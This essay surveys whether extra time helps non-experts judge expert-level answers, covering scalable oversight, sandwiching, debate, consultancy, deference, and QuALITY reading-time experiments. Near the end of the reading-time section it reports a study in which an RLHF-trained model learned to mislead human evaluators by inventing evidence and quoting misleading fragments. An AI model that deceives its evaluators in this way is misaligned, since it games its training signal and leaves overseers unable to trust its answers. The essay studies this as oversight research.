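# Whether more time lets non-expert humans evaluate expert-level answers

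## The question and the terms it needs

People often have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves. A patient chooses between two surgeons' recommendations, a juror between two expert witnesses, and a paid rater between two AI replies on a point of law. One way to help them is to give them more time. How much that helps depends on what they lack and what they can do with the extra time.

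One example is a dispute over a restaurant lease in San Jose, California. The lease ran for five years, to the end of 1969, and the tenant could extend it by giving the landlord at least six months' written notice. The tenant mailed the notice on June 5, 1969. The landlord said it never arrived and told the tenant to leave. Did the tenant extend the lease? Answer A is yes, because the notice counted once it was mailed. Answer B is no, because the notice had to reach the landlord.

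A layperson with one minute will probably pick B, since a letter nobody received hardly seems like notice. With twenty minutes and a search engine, she soon finds the general rule of contract law that an acceptance takes effect when it is sent, and she switches to A. Then she finds an exception in VITA's *When acceptance becomes effective*, a page in the contracting manual of Virginia's state IT agency. With an option contract, acceptance counts only on receipt. The tenant's right to extend was an option, so she goes back to B. If she has a week, she may find the decision in the case itself, *Palo Alto Town & Country Village, Inc. v. BBTC Company*, which Sullivan (1974) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court. The landlord had pointed out that most other jurisdictions require receipt. The court declined to follow them because a California statute of 1872 makes an acceptance complete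 on posting, so the right answer is A.

The layperson is hypothetical, but the lease and the rules are real. She was right for a poor reason after a few minutes of searching, wrong for a better reason after twenty minutes, and right again at the end of the week. Whether her final answer is right therefore depends on when she has to stop.

### Why anyone would pay for the extra time

Companies that build AI systems rely on judgments of this kind both to train a model and to test it. In training, they collect people's ratings of the model's outputs and adjust the model towards what the raters preferred. Training from human feedback therefore depends on people being able to recognise a good output, because a rater who can't tell a sound legal answer from a merely plausible one will reward both. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) starts from this dependence.

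Ordinary raters do well at simple jobs such as labelling images, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that they cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate or whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. One remedy is to hire experts. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney to help train models, according to a trade-press article, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) hired non-experts through a data-labelling firm that paid at least $20 an hour. The two figures are four years apart and the lower one is a minimum, but they suggest that an hour of the lawyer's time costs roughly as much as twenty hours of a layperson's. It therefore matters in practice whether twenty hours of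 lay work can replace one hour of expert work. Hiring experts is no longer a remedy once a system's answers draw on knowledge that no available expert has.

### The evaluator and the gap

The **evaluator**, or judge, is the person or AI model that must decide whether an answer is right. In the lease case, the evaluator is the layperson. A **non-expert** is someone without the training or knowledge that the question normally requires, so a heart surgeon is a non-expert on leases.

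The **expertise gap** is the difference in accuracy between experts and unaided non-experts on the same questions. Bowman and colleagues gave non-experts questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The non-experts averaged 57.2% with no help and no web search. The expert figure is 90%, so the gap is about 33 points.

Both figures behind that gap are less certain than they look. The 90% is an earlier guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the experiment did not measure it. The 57.2% is an average over four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person, who scored 84% unaided and seemed unusually good at trivia. Including that person would have raised the average to about 63% and narrowed the gap to about 27 points.

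An **access gap** is an expertise gap that exists only because the evaluator has not seen a text that the expert has read. Researchers can create one by limiting reading time. QuALITY is a set of four-option questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, each of which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes. The participants answered 48.6% of questions correctly, compared with a published 93.5% for people without the time limit. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), from earlier that year, describes reading time as playing the role of expertise, so the "expert" is someone who has finished the story.

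The distinction matters because more time closes an access gap almost by definition, while a surgeon's knowledge is not contained in one document that a beginner can read quickly. The lease question falls between these cases. A layperson who is given the 1974 opinion only has to read it. Without it, she has to suspect that California law might differ from other states' law, and that suspicion is most of what a lawyer's training would have given her.

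### Supervising a system that knows more

**Scalable oversight** covers methods for supervising AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. For example, non-lawyers might check one AI's legal answers with the help of another AI. Researchers hope these methods will keep working after models pass human level, which makes them awkward to test, because a researcher needs to know the right answer to tell whether the supervision worked.

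Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021. In **sandwiching**, researchers pick a task on which a model is already more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and they must do it without the experts. Only at the end do the experts come in, to see how well the non-experts did. Bowman and colleagues, who ran an early version with the known answers to test questions in place of the experts, spell out the steps:

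1. The non-experts try one technique after another until they are convinced that the model is performing well.
2. The experts check whether that conviction was justified, by comparing the result with what their own careful supervision would have produced.
3. The researchers change the technique and repeat the whole thing, aiming for one that non-experts could trust on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them.

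The ban on expert help extends to anything experts have already written. In Cotra's medical example, people with no clinical training try to get sound health advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. The layperson with the lease would have broken the rule by reading a judge's opinion. Experiments that let people search the web are therefore an easier test than the original proposal. They measure how well non-experts can use what experts have published, and there may be nothing to find on a question that no expert has yet answered.

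Two arrangements for advising the evaluator are common. In a **debate**, two debaters defend opposing answers and a less informed judge picks one. For example, one debater might argue to the layperson that posting the letter was enough, and the other that it had to arrive. The method relies on true arguments being consistently more persuasive to the judge, and experimental results differ on how often they are. In a **consultancy**, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is the right one half the time. The layperson might hear only the case for receipt, without knowing whether it is the right answer. In *open* consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use an AI system.

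**Deference** means adopting the model's answer without judging it independently. The layperson defers if she reads "B" at the bottom of the AI's reply and ticks B. If she defers on every question, she scores 50% under ordinary consultancy, whatever the questions, and matches the adviser's accuracy under open consultancy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran open consultancy with an AI adviser that was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant could have scored 75% by copying every answer without evaluating anything. A high score in such an experiment is weak evidence of good judgment until it is compared with the score from copying.

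**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. A well-calibrated person who says "80% sure" on fifty questions gets about forty of them right. Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five levels of confidence, took the difference between confidence and accuracy at each level, and averaged the differences over the five levels to get the calibration error. If people who claim 42% confidence are right 39% of the time, the error at that level is 3 points. Their unaided participants had a calibration error of 6 points on MMLU and 17 on the timed stories. Calibration matters when studying time because an evaluator who feels sure too early will stop too early.

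### What "more time" can mean

"More time" can mean at least four different things. The simplest is a longer limit for the same person with the same materials. An extra hour alone with the lease would let the layperson read the notice clause closely, but she still would not know how California law treats lost letters. People also stop before the limit, so the time a participant uses can be less than the time an experimenter allows.

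Another is access to more material, such as the rest of the story, a textbook or the internet. Time matters here mostly because evaluators need it to read, and five minutes with the right page can be more useful than a day without it.

The evaluator may also get more exchanges with an adviser, such as further questions to a chatbot or further rounds of rebuttal between debaters. What she gains from them depends on what the adviser knows and whether it is trying to help her. More turns with an adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer could leave her worse off.

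Last, more time can mean more sessions, in which someone returns to the work over days or weeks. Recchia and colleagues had participants work through 48 questions over several weeks, with about twenty minutes of online research on each, or some sixteen hours per person. This gave participants a lot of practice, but they didn't spend those hours returning to a single question, such as one lease dispute, every evening for a week.

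Most experiments change more than one of these at once. A longer time limit on a QuALITY story also lets the reader see more of the story, and a longer conversation takes more minutes. A result about one of these does not carry over to the others without further argument.

### Answering and judging

Answering a question and judging an answer already given are different tasks, even when both end in a choice between A and B, because the person judging has already seen an answer. Recchia and colleagues separated the two by asking participants for a probability three times. The first request came before they saw the AI's answer and measured answering, while the later two, just after they saw it and again after the research, measured judging.

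Judging an answer can be much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 times 97 does takes one line of arithmetic. However, seeing an answer can also bias the person judging it. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct, from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Suppose an AI system tells the layperson that the tenant lost the lease because notice under an option takes effect on receipt. That rule exists, and most of what she finds online will support it. But the answer omits that California's rule is different, and she won't discover this by spending twenty minutes confirming the sentences in front of her.

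### Chance, and the share of the gap closed

Scores on questions with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable, because blind guessing gets 25% right with four options and 50% with two. The unaided MMLU participants scored 57.2% on four-option questions, while unaided participants in the first of Recchia and colleagues' two studies scored 55% on two-option questions. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share of questions they know is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is accuracy and *c* is the chance level. That share is about 43% for the first group and 10% for the second. The formula is crude, because people also half-know things and rule out silly options, but it shows that a score of 55% on two-option questions can reflect very little knowledge.

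To compare studies with different starting points, it helps to express the gain from extra time as a share of what there was to gain:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with more time − accuracy with less time) / (expert accuracy − accuracy with less time)

Suppose a group of laypeople answers a hundred two-option questions on contract law. They get 55% right with one minute per question, 69% with twenty minutes and 76% with a week. Lawyers get 90%. Twenty minutes closes (69 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 14/35, or 40%, of the gap between the laypeople's one-minute score and the lawyers' score. A week closes 21/35, or 60%, so most of the improvement comes in the first twenty minutes.

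Correcting for guessing doesn't change this share, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, but the share depends heavily on the expert score. If the lawyers had really scored 83%, the same twenty minutes would have closed half the gap. A share calculated from an estimated ceiling, like MMLU's 90%, is therefore also an estimate. The share is erratic when the gap is small, since a few lucky answers can appear to close half of it. It can also be negative. If most of the questions were like the San Jose lease, a group stopped just after finding the exception would score worse than one stopped a few minutes earlier.

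## How accuracy can depend on time, and how to measure it

Whether twenty more minutes help an evaluator depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. Random errors tend to cancel out as she keeps working, but a misunderstanding persists because it affects how she reads every page. Simple arithmetic shows that accuracy in the two cases is similar at first but ends up far apart.

### Adding up weak hints

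The arithmetic comes from a theory called sequential sampling, which Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces to statistical work by Alan Turing and Abraham Wald. For example, an inspector deciding whether to reject a batch of goods examines one item after another. Each item takes time, and she stops once the evidence is strong enough for the risk of error she will accept. Psychologists later proposed that people comparing things such as the lengths of two lines gather successive impressions in much the same way. If they stop early, they answer sooner but make more mistakes, which is the speed-accuracy trade-off.

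Now suppose an evaluator must choose between A and B, and each minute of work gives her one hint. The hints point towards the right answer by an average amount *m*, but individual hints vary around that average with standard deviation *s*. After *t* minutes she adds them up and picks the answer that the total favours. The average total is *mt*. Its standard deviation is only *s*√*t*, because independent errors partly cancel. Her accuracy is therefore

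accuracy = Φ(*mt* / (*s*√*t*)) = Φ(*m*√*t* / *s*)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its middle, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

If the hints are weak, with *m*/*s* = 0.1, she is right 54% of the time after one minute, 69% after 25 minutes and 84% after 100. Doubling *m*√*t*/*s* requires four times as much time, so she needs 400 minutes to reach 98%. With enough time, she could in principle reach any accuracy.

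### Errors that more time does not remove

A non-expert usually has a further problem. Suppose she misunderstands something about the subject, and this shifts every hint on a given question by the same amount. The shift varies from question to question, sometimes towards the truth and sometimes away from it, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *b*. Unlike the chance errors, it grows in step with *t*, so her accuracy becomes

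accuracy = Φ(*mt* / √(*s*²*t* + *b*²*t*²)) = Φ(*m* / √(*s*²/*t* + *b*²))

In the second form, *s*²/*t* shrinks toward zero as *t* grows, so accuracy approaches a ceiling of Φ(*m*/*b*). With *m* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, that ceiling is 69%.

The average hint can also favor the wrong answer, in which case *m* is negative and more time makes the evaluator less accurate. This could happen on questions where most search results give a rule that doesn't apply, or where a persuasive adviser argues for the wrong answer.

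| Minutes | Chance errors only (*m* = 0.1, *s* = 1) | Misunderstanding added (*b* = 0.2) | Misleading hints (*m* = −0.1, *b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| 4 | 58% | 57% | 42% |
| 25 | 69% | 64% | 31% |
| 100 | 84% | 67% | 16% |
| 400 | 98% | 69% | 2% |

The ceiling exists because the misunderstanding outweighs the truth on 31% of the questions. The evaluator drifts towards the wrong answer on those and towards the right one on the others. An experiment comparing one minute with four would barely distinguish someone with this ceiling from someone without it, even though their accuracy differs by 17 points by 100 minutes.

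Teaching an evaluator can therefore raise her accuracy more than giving her extra time. If explaining the subject to her halved *b*, she would reach 67% accuracy in 25 minutes instead of 100, and her ceiling would rise from 69% to 84%.

The values of *m*, *s* and *b* are invented for illustration, not fitted to data. Researchers typically apply models of this kind to very fast two-option decisions, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes. Hints also don't arrive at a steady rate in real research. A layperson working on the San Jose lease might learn little for three evenings and then find the court's opinion, which settles the question in ten minutes.

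Experiments do support the levelling off, though on a scale of fractions of a second. Researchers commonly fit their data with a curve that starts at chance, rises after some delay, and flattens. Heitz and Engle had people name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH within deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. Those with low working memory capacity gained accuracy more slowly than those with high capacity, but both groups seemed to reach the same peak. Extra time can close a gap like that, but not one between people whose curves flatten at different heights. Much of the question about non-experts is which kind of gap separates them from experts.

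### Why time used is a poor guide

The easiest way to study time is to let people work at their own pace, record how long they take, and check whether the slower answers are more accurate. But hard questions take longer, and so do careful people, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. The table below shows two invented studies of 200 answers each, in which a quick answer takes two minutes and a slow one takes ten.

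| Invented study | Group | Correct after 2 minutes | Correct after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions differ | Easy questions | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| | Hard questions | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| | **All** | **74 of 100 (74%)** | **66 of 100 (66%)** |
| People differ | Careful people | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| | Hasty people | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
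| | **All** | **64 of 100 (64%)** | **76 of 100 (76%)** |

When the questions differ in difficulty, taking longer is associated with ten points more accuracy on both easy and hard questions. The slow answers still look eight points worse overall because most of them are to hard questions. When the people differ in how careful they are, time doesn't affect anyone's accuracy, but the slow answers look twelve points better because careful people gave most of them. Counting the turns in a conversation with a chatbot has the same problem.

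Both patterns appear in real data, sometimes together. In *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, people solving visual pattern puzzles took longer on harder puzzles, and the better performers were slower overall. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, examined 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent relation between time and accuracy. Time was typically a weak predictor of accuracy.

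Matching questions by apparent difficulty doesn't fully solve this. People who work at their own pace tend to stop when they feel sure, which happens sooner when the evidence is clear to them. Slow answers therefore come disproportionately from cases where the evidence was weak for that person. In the simulations in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, slower answers were less accurate once the strength of the evidence varied enough between trials. That variation corresponds to the misunderstanding *b* in the arithmetic above. Other kinds of variation have the opposite effect. According to *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, accuracy can rise with time when people lean towards one answer before seeing any evidence.

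Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, gave self-paced tests to 2,640 applicants to German medical schools and found that the relation between time and accuracy depended on the type of question. On pattern puzzles, faster answers were more often right, except among weaker applicants facing hard puzzles, who did better when they took longer. On verbal reasoning, slower answers were more often right. On questions of scientific knowledge, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. Krämer and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions differ because their difficulty depends mainly on whether a person has already learned the fact. That fits the idea that thinking for longer won't supply a missing fact, though self-paced data can't prove it, and the applicants couldn't look anything up.

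### What random limits fix, and what they add

The remedy is to assign time limits at random. Each group then gets a similar mix of easy and hard questions, and of careful and hasty people. If a coin toss had set the times in the invented study with easy and hard questions, and accuracy for each combination of difficulty and time limit had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have been 65% with the short limit and 75% with the long one. The experimenter would have seen the true ten-point gain without having to know which questions were hard.

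In *Spontaneous and imposed speed of cognitive test responses*, De Boeck, Chen and Davison (2017) gave a cognitive test with and without a time limit on each question. The limit lowered accuracy, but within each condition the faster answers were more accurate. Someone who looked only at how long people chose to spend would have wrongly concluded that less time helps. De Boeck and colleagues suggest that people's mental capacity varied during the test, so that in their better moments they were both quicker and more often right.

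One problem with randomly assigning time limits is that a limit changes how people work as well as how long they work. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, randomly assigned 295 students to solve 18 pattern puzzles with no limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Students without a limit took 12 minutes on average, and nearly all finished within 20. Nearly all of those given 20 minutes could therefore have worked at the same pace, but they finished in about 10 minutes and scored 0.35 standard deviations lower. The 10-minute group used only 8 minutes. Students under a limit hurried from the first puzzle, and they were less accurate even when they spent as long on a puzzle as students without a limit.

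An experiment like this measures the effect of telling people that they have 20 minutes, including any effect on their nerves and strategy. People may therefore do better without the limit even if they don't use the extra minutes. Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020), in *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect*, found in three experiments that instructions to be quick and actual deadlines gave different trade-offs between speed and accuracy. One alternative Heitz describes is to make people answer at an unpredictable signal. Because they can't plan for the signal, they all begin in the same frame of mind, and the experimenter gets their best guess at that moment.

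### A randomised test with sick aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested time pressure with and without AI advice. Online participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. For each alien, they saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to work out which medicine used the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. Participants under time pressure saw two clocks, one for the session and one counting down 60 seconds for each alien. If they overran the 60 seconds, the number turned red, but there was no other consequence.

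In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in alternate blocks. Without AI advice, players scored 0.58 and took about 63 seconds per alien when the clocks were off, and scored 0.59 and took about 41 seconds when they were on. On those figures, players could spend about a third less time without scoring lower.

But players who had worked against the clock kept up nearly the same pace after it disappeared, so a lot of the work in the "unhurried" blocks was still hurried. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 new people, each of whom did a single 20-minute block with the clocks either on or off throughout. This time the unaided score fell from 0.66 at about 86 seconds to 0.51 at about 44 seconds.

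The second experiment is the better test, and it suggests that halving the time lowered scores by about 15 points. The estimate is rough because only around forty of the 316 players worked without AI. The standard errors of the two scores are 6 and 3 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from a couple of points to nearly thirty. The task is also one where extra time ought to help, since everything players needed was on the screen and they didn't need specialist knowledge.

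The scores of players who saw an AI recommendation before answering fell much less, from 0.77 at 76 seconds to 0.74 at 41 seconds. The AI scored 0.70 by itself, and hurried players relied on it more. They gave the same answer as the AI in 59% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 41% for unhurried players. Deference can thus hide the effect of having less time. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would conclude that these players hardly needed the extra half minute, although they had mostly used it to judge for themselves.

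A smaller pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found an effect in the same direction. The weight its 28 participants gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

### Evaluation time in recent experiments

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is the clearest recent test of a longer time limit. The researchers randomly gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read conflicting documents of varying trustworthiness and write an essay defending a decision. They also varied access to a chatbot, which people had for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout, or never. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started without it when the limit was 10 minutes, but worse ones when it was 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays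 of people who started without the chatbot and did little for the others.

The outcome was the quality of an essay, scored mainly on the arguments people drew from the documents, so the scores aren't percentages of right answers. Still, the result suggests that *m* in the arithmetic isn't fixed for each person. Two people with the same 30 minutes may gather evidence at very different rates, depending on whether they read the documents or a summary.

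In several other experiments, researchers randomised something other than evaluation time and measured time as an outcome. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) deliberated longer when more was at stake, and tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to respond to extremely persuasive AI explanations, but their overall accuracy did not differ. These results show that an evaluator can spend more time without becoming more accurate. They don't show that long deliberation causes bad judgment, since the stakes and the persuasive text may have affected both time and judgment.

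Some researchers divide accuracy by time instead. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot for people who then had to find errors in passages. The quickest group took 17.4 minutes, compared with 22.2 for users of a standard chatbot, and had more accuracy per minute. This ratio suits someone who has many passages to check and little to lose from a mistake. However, fast guessing can score higher than careful work. A person who spends one minute tossing a coin to answer two-option questions averages 50 points of accuracy per minute, while one who works for 20 minutes and gets 90% right scores 4.5.

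Experimenters often set a time limit and never vary it. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can complete freelance projects, asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes judging whether the AI's work on each project was acceptable. It reasoned that current AI work often has glaring errors that people spot quickly, and it expects evaluation to take longer as the work improves. If the limit stayed at 20 minutes while errors became harder to find, evaluators would miss more of them, and the measured success rate would rise partly for that reason.

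## Time to read the source text

The simplest way to use extra time is to read the source text. An access gap is a good test of how much reading helps, because the evaluator lacks only the time to get through the text. Most of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues gave to people with a five-minute limit.

### Hurried and unhurried readers

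For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so that a computer program would have to understand a whole text to do well. They collected 381 texts. Three quarters are stories from the free library Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching. For each text they were given, the writers read the whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

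Pang and colleagues had five people answer each question under time pressure. These people could study the question and the options for as long as they liked, but they saw the text for only 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search it for keywords. They then had five seconds to answer without the text. Another three to five people read the whole text without a time limit and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 online workers, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain a difference in their scores.

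The hurried readers got 48.2% right. The unhurried ones agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time, but their own votes had helped to decide that answer. For a more independent test, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, with three readers per question and no time limit. The majority answer of the three was right 93.5% of the time, so having time to read the text raised accuracy by about 45 points.

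Hurried readers' scores also rose without any extra time, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because the readers learned better ways to search. Pang and colleagues also dropped some weaker workers, which may explain part of the rise.

### Why the usual figures exaggerate the gap

People often quote a larger gap, which comes from a "hard" subset of about half the questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) notes that unhurried readers reach 89% on this subset and hurried readers get less than 50%. Pang and colleagues put a question in the subset when most of its five hurried readers got it wrong, so at most two could have been right. The hurried score on the subset therefore could not exceed 40%, whatever the questions were like.

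Luck alone would produce much of this. Suppose every question were equally difficult and each hurried reader had a 48% chance of getting it right. On about 54% of the questions, at least three of the five readers would still be wrong, and those questions would become the hard subset. The readers would score 31% on the hard subset and 68% on the rest. Five new people answering the same questions under the same time limit would score 48% on both.

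New unhurried readers scored 89.1% on the hard questions and 97.0% on the others, so the hard questions were not hard just by chance; they are harder even for someone who has read the story. Still, the comparison across all questions is a fairer measure of how much reading time helps. Hurried readers scored 48.2% and unhurried readers scored 93.5%.

### How much of a story fits into a minute

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read 238 words of English non-fiction a minute, or 260 words of fiction. At a round 250 words a minute, a reader gets this far into a story of 5,000 words:

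| Time with the text | Words read | Share of the story |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 188 | 4% |
| 90 seconds | 375 | 7.5% |
| 3 minutes | 750 | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 1,250 | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 5,000 | 100% |

A length of 5,000 words fits the science fiction, but the average across all 381 texts is closer to 4,000. Using that average would make each partial share about a quarter larger.

In 45 seconds, a reader can get through 4% of the story. If she read from the first line, knew the answer only when it came up in that 4%, and guessed at the other questions, she would score about 28%. Readers given 45 seconds scored 48.2%, helped by keyword searches and by the answer options. A language model that Pang and colleagues trained on the questions and options without the stories scored 43.3%. Some wrong options are evidently implausible enough to rule out without reading the story, so the 48.2%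 may reflect little actual reading.

Most of the answers don't depend on the whole story either. The unhurried readers judged that 81% of the hard questions required at least a long paragraph or two of the text, but that only 26% required a third of it or more. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 of the questions, likewise found that a reader could answer most of them from extracted paragraphs. A hurried reader's main problem is not knowing which paragraphs to read, and reading the whole story is a slow but reliable way to find them.

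AI models have a milder form of the same problem. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of question answering on long documents, even the best results from models given every page were 2.3 to 4.8 points lower than those from models given only the pages with the evidence.

### Ninety seconds, with and without help

If finding the right paragraphs is most of the work, someone who has read the story should be able to help by pointing to them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They cut each QuALITY question down to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen hired writers read the stories and defended each option they were given with an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three quotations, or snippets, of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge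 picked the option they had defended, so those defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each story and then 30 more to choose an answer. They worked under three conditions in turn: with the story alone, with the story and snippets they could click to jump to the matching place in the text, and with the story, the snippets and the arguments.

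Parrish and colleagues split the scores into three groups of questions, according to how they had chosen the wrong option. Judges with only the story got between 62.5% and 70.2% right, depending on the group. With snippets they got between 72.3% and 74.0%, a gain of 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered the scores by 2 to 5 points, to between 67.7% and 71.7%.

The snippets for a question totaled at most about 1,200 characters, which takes less than a minute to read. They were useful because people who knew the whole story picked them, even though half of those people were defending a wrong answer.

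The arguments may not have helped because judges had too little time to read them. Two full-length arguments with their snippets come to around 400 words, which take more than 90 seconds to read, before the judge has looked at the story. Judges in that condition spent a median of 57 seconds in total. Bowman, one of the researchers, said afterwards that a single round of arguments only works with an extremely careful judge, which the time limit didn't allow.

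Workers in this experiment who spent longer on average were no more accurate, but this is weak evidence about the effect of time because the workers set their own pace.

Better evidence comes from a pilot in which Parrish and colleagues set time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in performance. Judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. Where accuracy did rise with the limit, it rose most for judges who had only the story. The researchers made some of these changes between rounds, so practice may have affected the comparison.

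A large gain would have been surprising. Going from 60 to 120 seconds lets judges read 250 more words, or 5% of a story. If that extra reading gave them the answer to 5% of the questions they would otherwise have guessed on, their accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

The workers also had little reason to use the extra time. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, or 41 cents on average at 65% accuracy. At 90 seconds a question, that is about 27 cents a minute. Spending another minute on a question would have paid as well as moving on only if it raised the chance of a right answer by 68 percentage points. Most of the workers in the main experiment submitted before the 90 seconds were up. The pilot therefore measured the effect of allowing a little more time to workers who were paid to hurry, a common situation in data labelling,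 rather than the effect of making them read for two minutes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 evaluators had three minutes with a QuALITY text, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. They used the full three minutes and were still wrong on 41% to 43% of the questions. After further training made the model more persuasive but hardly more accurate, they were wrong on 48% to 59%, about as often as if they had guessed at random. The model sometimes made up evidence or picked misleading fragments of the text, and an evaluator who has time to read only 15% of a story will often miss the passage that shows this.

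### Five minutes, and the option of not answering

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then gave judges enough time to read the arguments. In a pilot, 32 freelancers judged the arguments and snippets at their own pace and then opened the story for up to five minutes. The researchers kept the 16 who did best. Three quarters of their first judgments took 101 seconds or less, and three quarters of their judgments with the story open took 195 seconds or less. These times add up to just under five minutes, and the researchers made five minutes the limit for each judgment in the main experiment.

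Five minutes was therefore more than good judges chose to spend, but only a quarter of the time they would have needed to read the story.

All the judges now had the story and the snippets, and the experiment tested whether arguments added anything. Judges could abstain, and at first the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure of the answer. The researchers raised that threshold to 75% for later questions because judges were more confident than expected. The table shows the first judgments. The last column, which excludes abstentions, is calculated from the other figures.

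| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Arguments, 60% threshold | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| No arguments, 75% threshold | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Arguments, 75% threshold | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

The arguments did not help here either, so a lack of time to read them can't fully explain the earlier result. With abstentions excluded, none of the differences was statistically significant.

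Raising the reward for abstaining made judges give fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer correct ones. Without arguments, the share of wrong answers fell by 3.4 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 11.5. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, about 77% of the answers these judges withheld would have been correct, so they had only a rough sense of which of their answers were wrong. With arguments, the same calculation gives 63%, so a larger share of the withheld answers would have been wrong. But the main effect was to undo harm that the arguments had done when the reward for abstaining was lower.

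The judges then judged the same question again, with up to five more minutes. Those in the argument condition also saw a rebuttal of each argument. Under the 60% threshold, accuracy barely changed. Judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time on both occasions, and judges with arguments went from 72.8% to 72.2%. Under the 75% threshold, correct answers rose by 3 to 4 points while wrong answers stayed level, so some judges who had abstained found the right answer when they looked again. If this result holds up, a few more minutes help slightly.

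### Where extra reading time pays

In these experiments, small extensions raised scores very little when people still lacked time to read the whole text, but reading all of it raised scores a great deal. Even going from 45 seconds to five minutes may not help much. Without help, Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 48.6% in five minutes, almost the same as Pang and colleagues' readers scored in 45 seconds, although the two studies tested different people.

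If accuracy rose in proportion to the share of the story read, five minutes should give about a quarter of the benefit of reading all of it. The gain is smaller, probably because readers answer the easy questions first. They can settle some questions within a minute by searching for keywords and looking at the options, but the others depend on paragraphs they can find only by reading on. None of these experiments tested a limit between five minutes and unlimited time, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy climbs steadily over the next fifteen minutes or jumps once the reader reaches the end.

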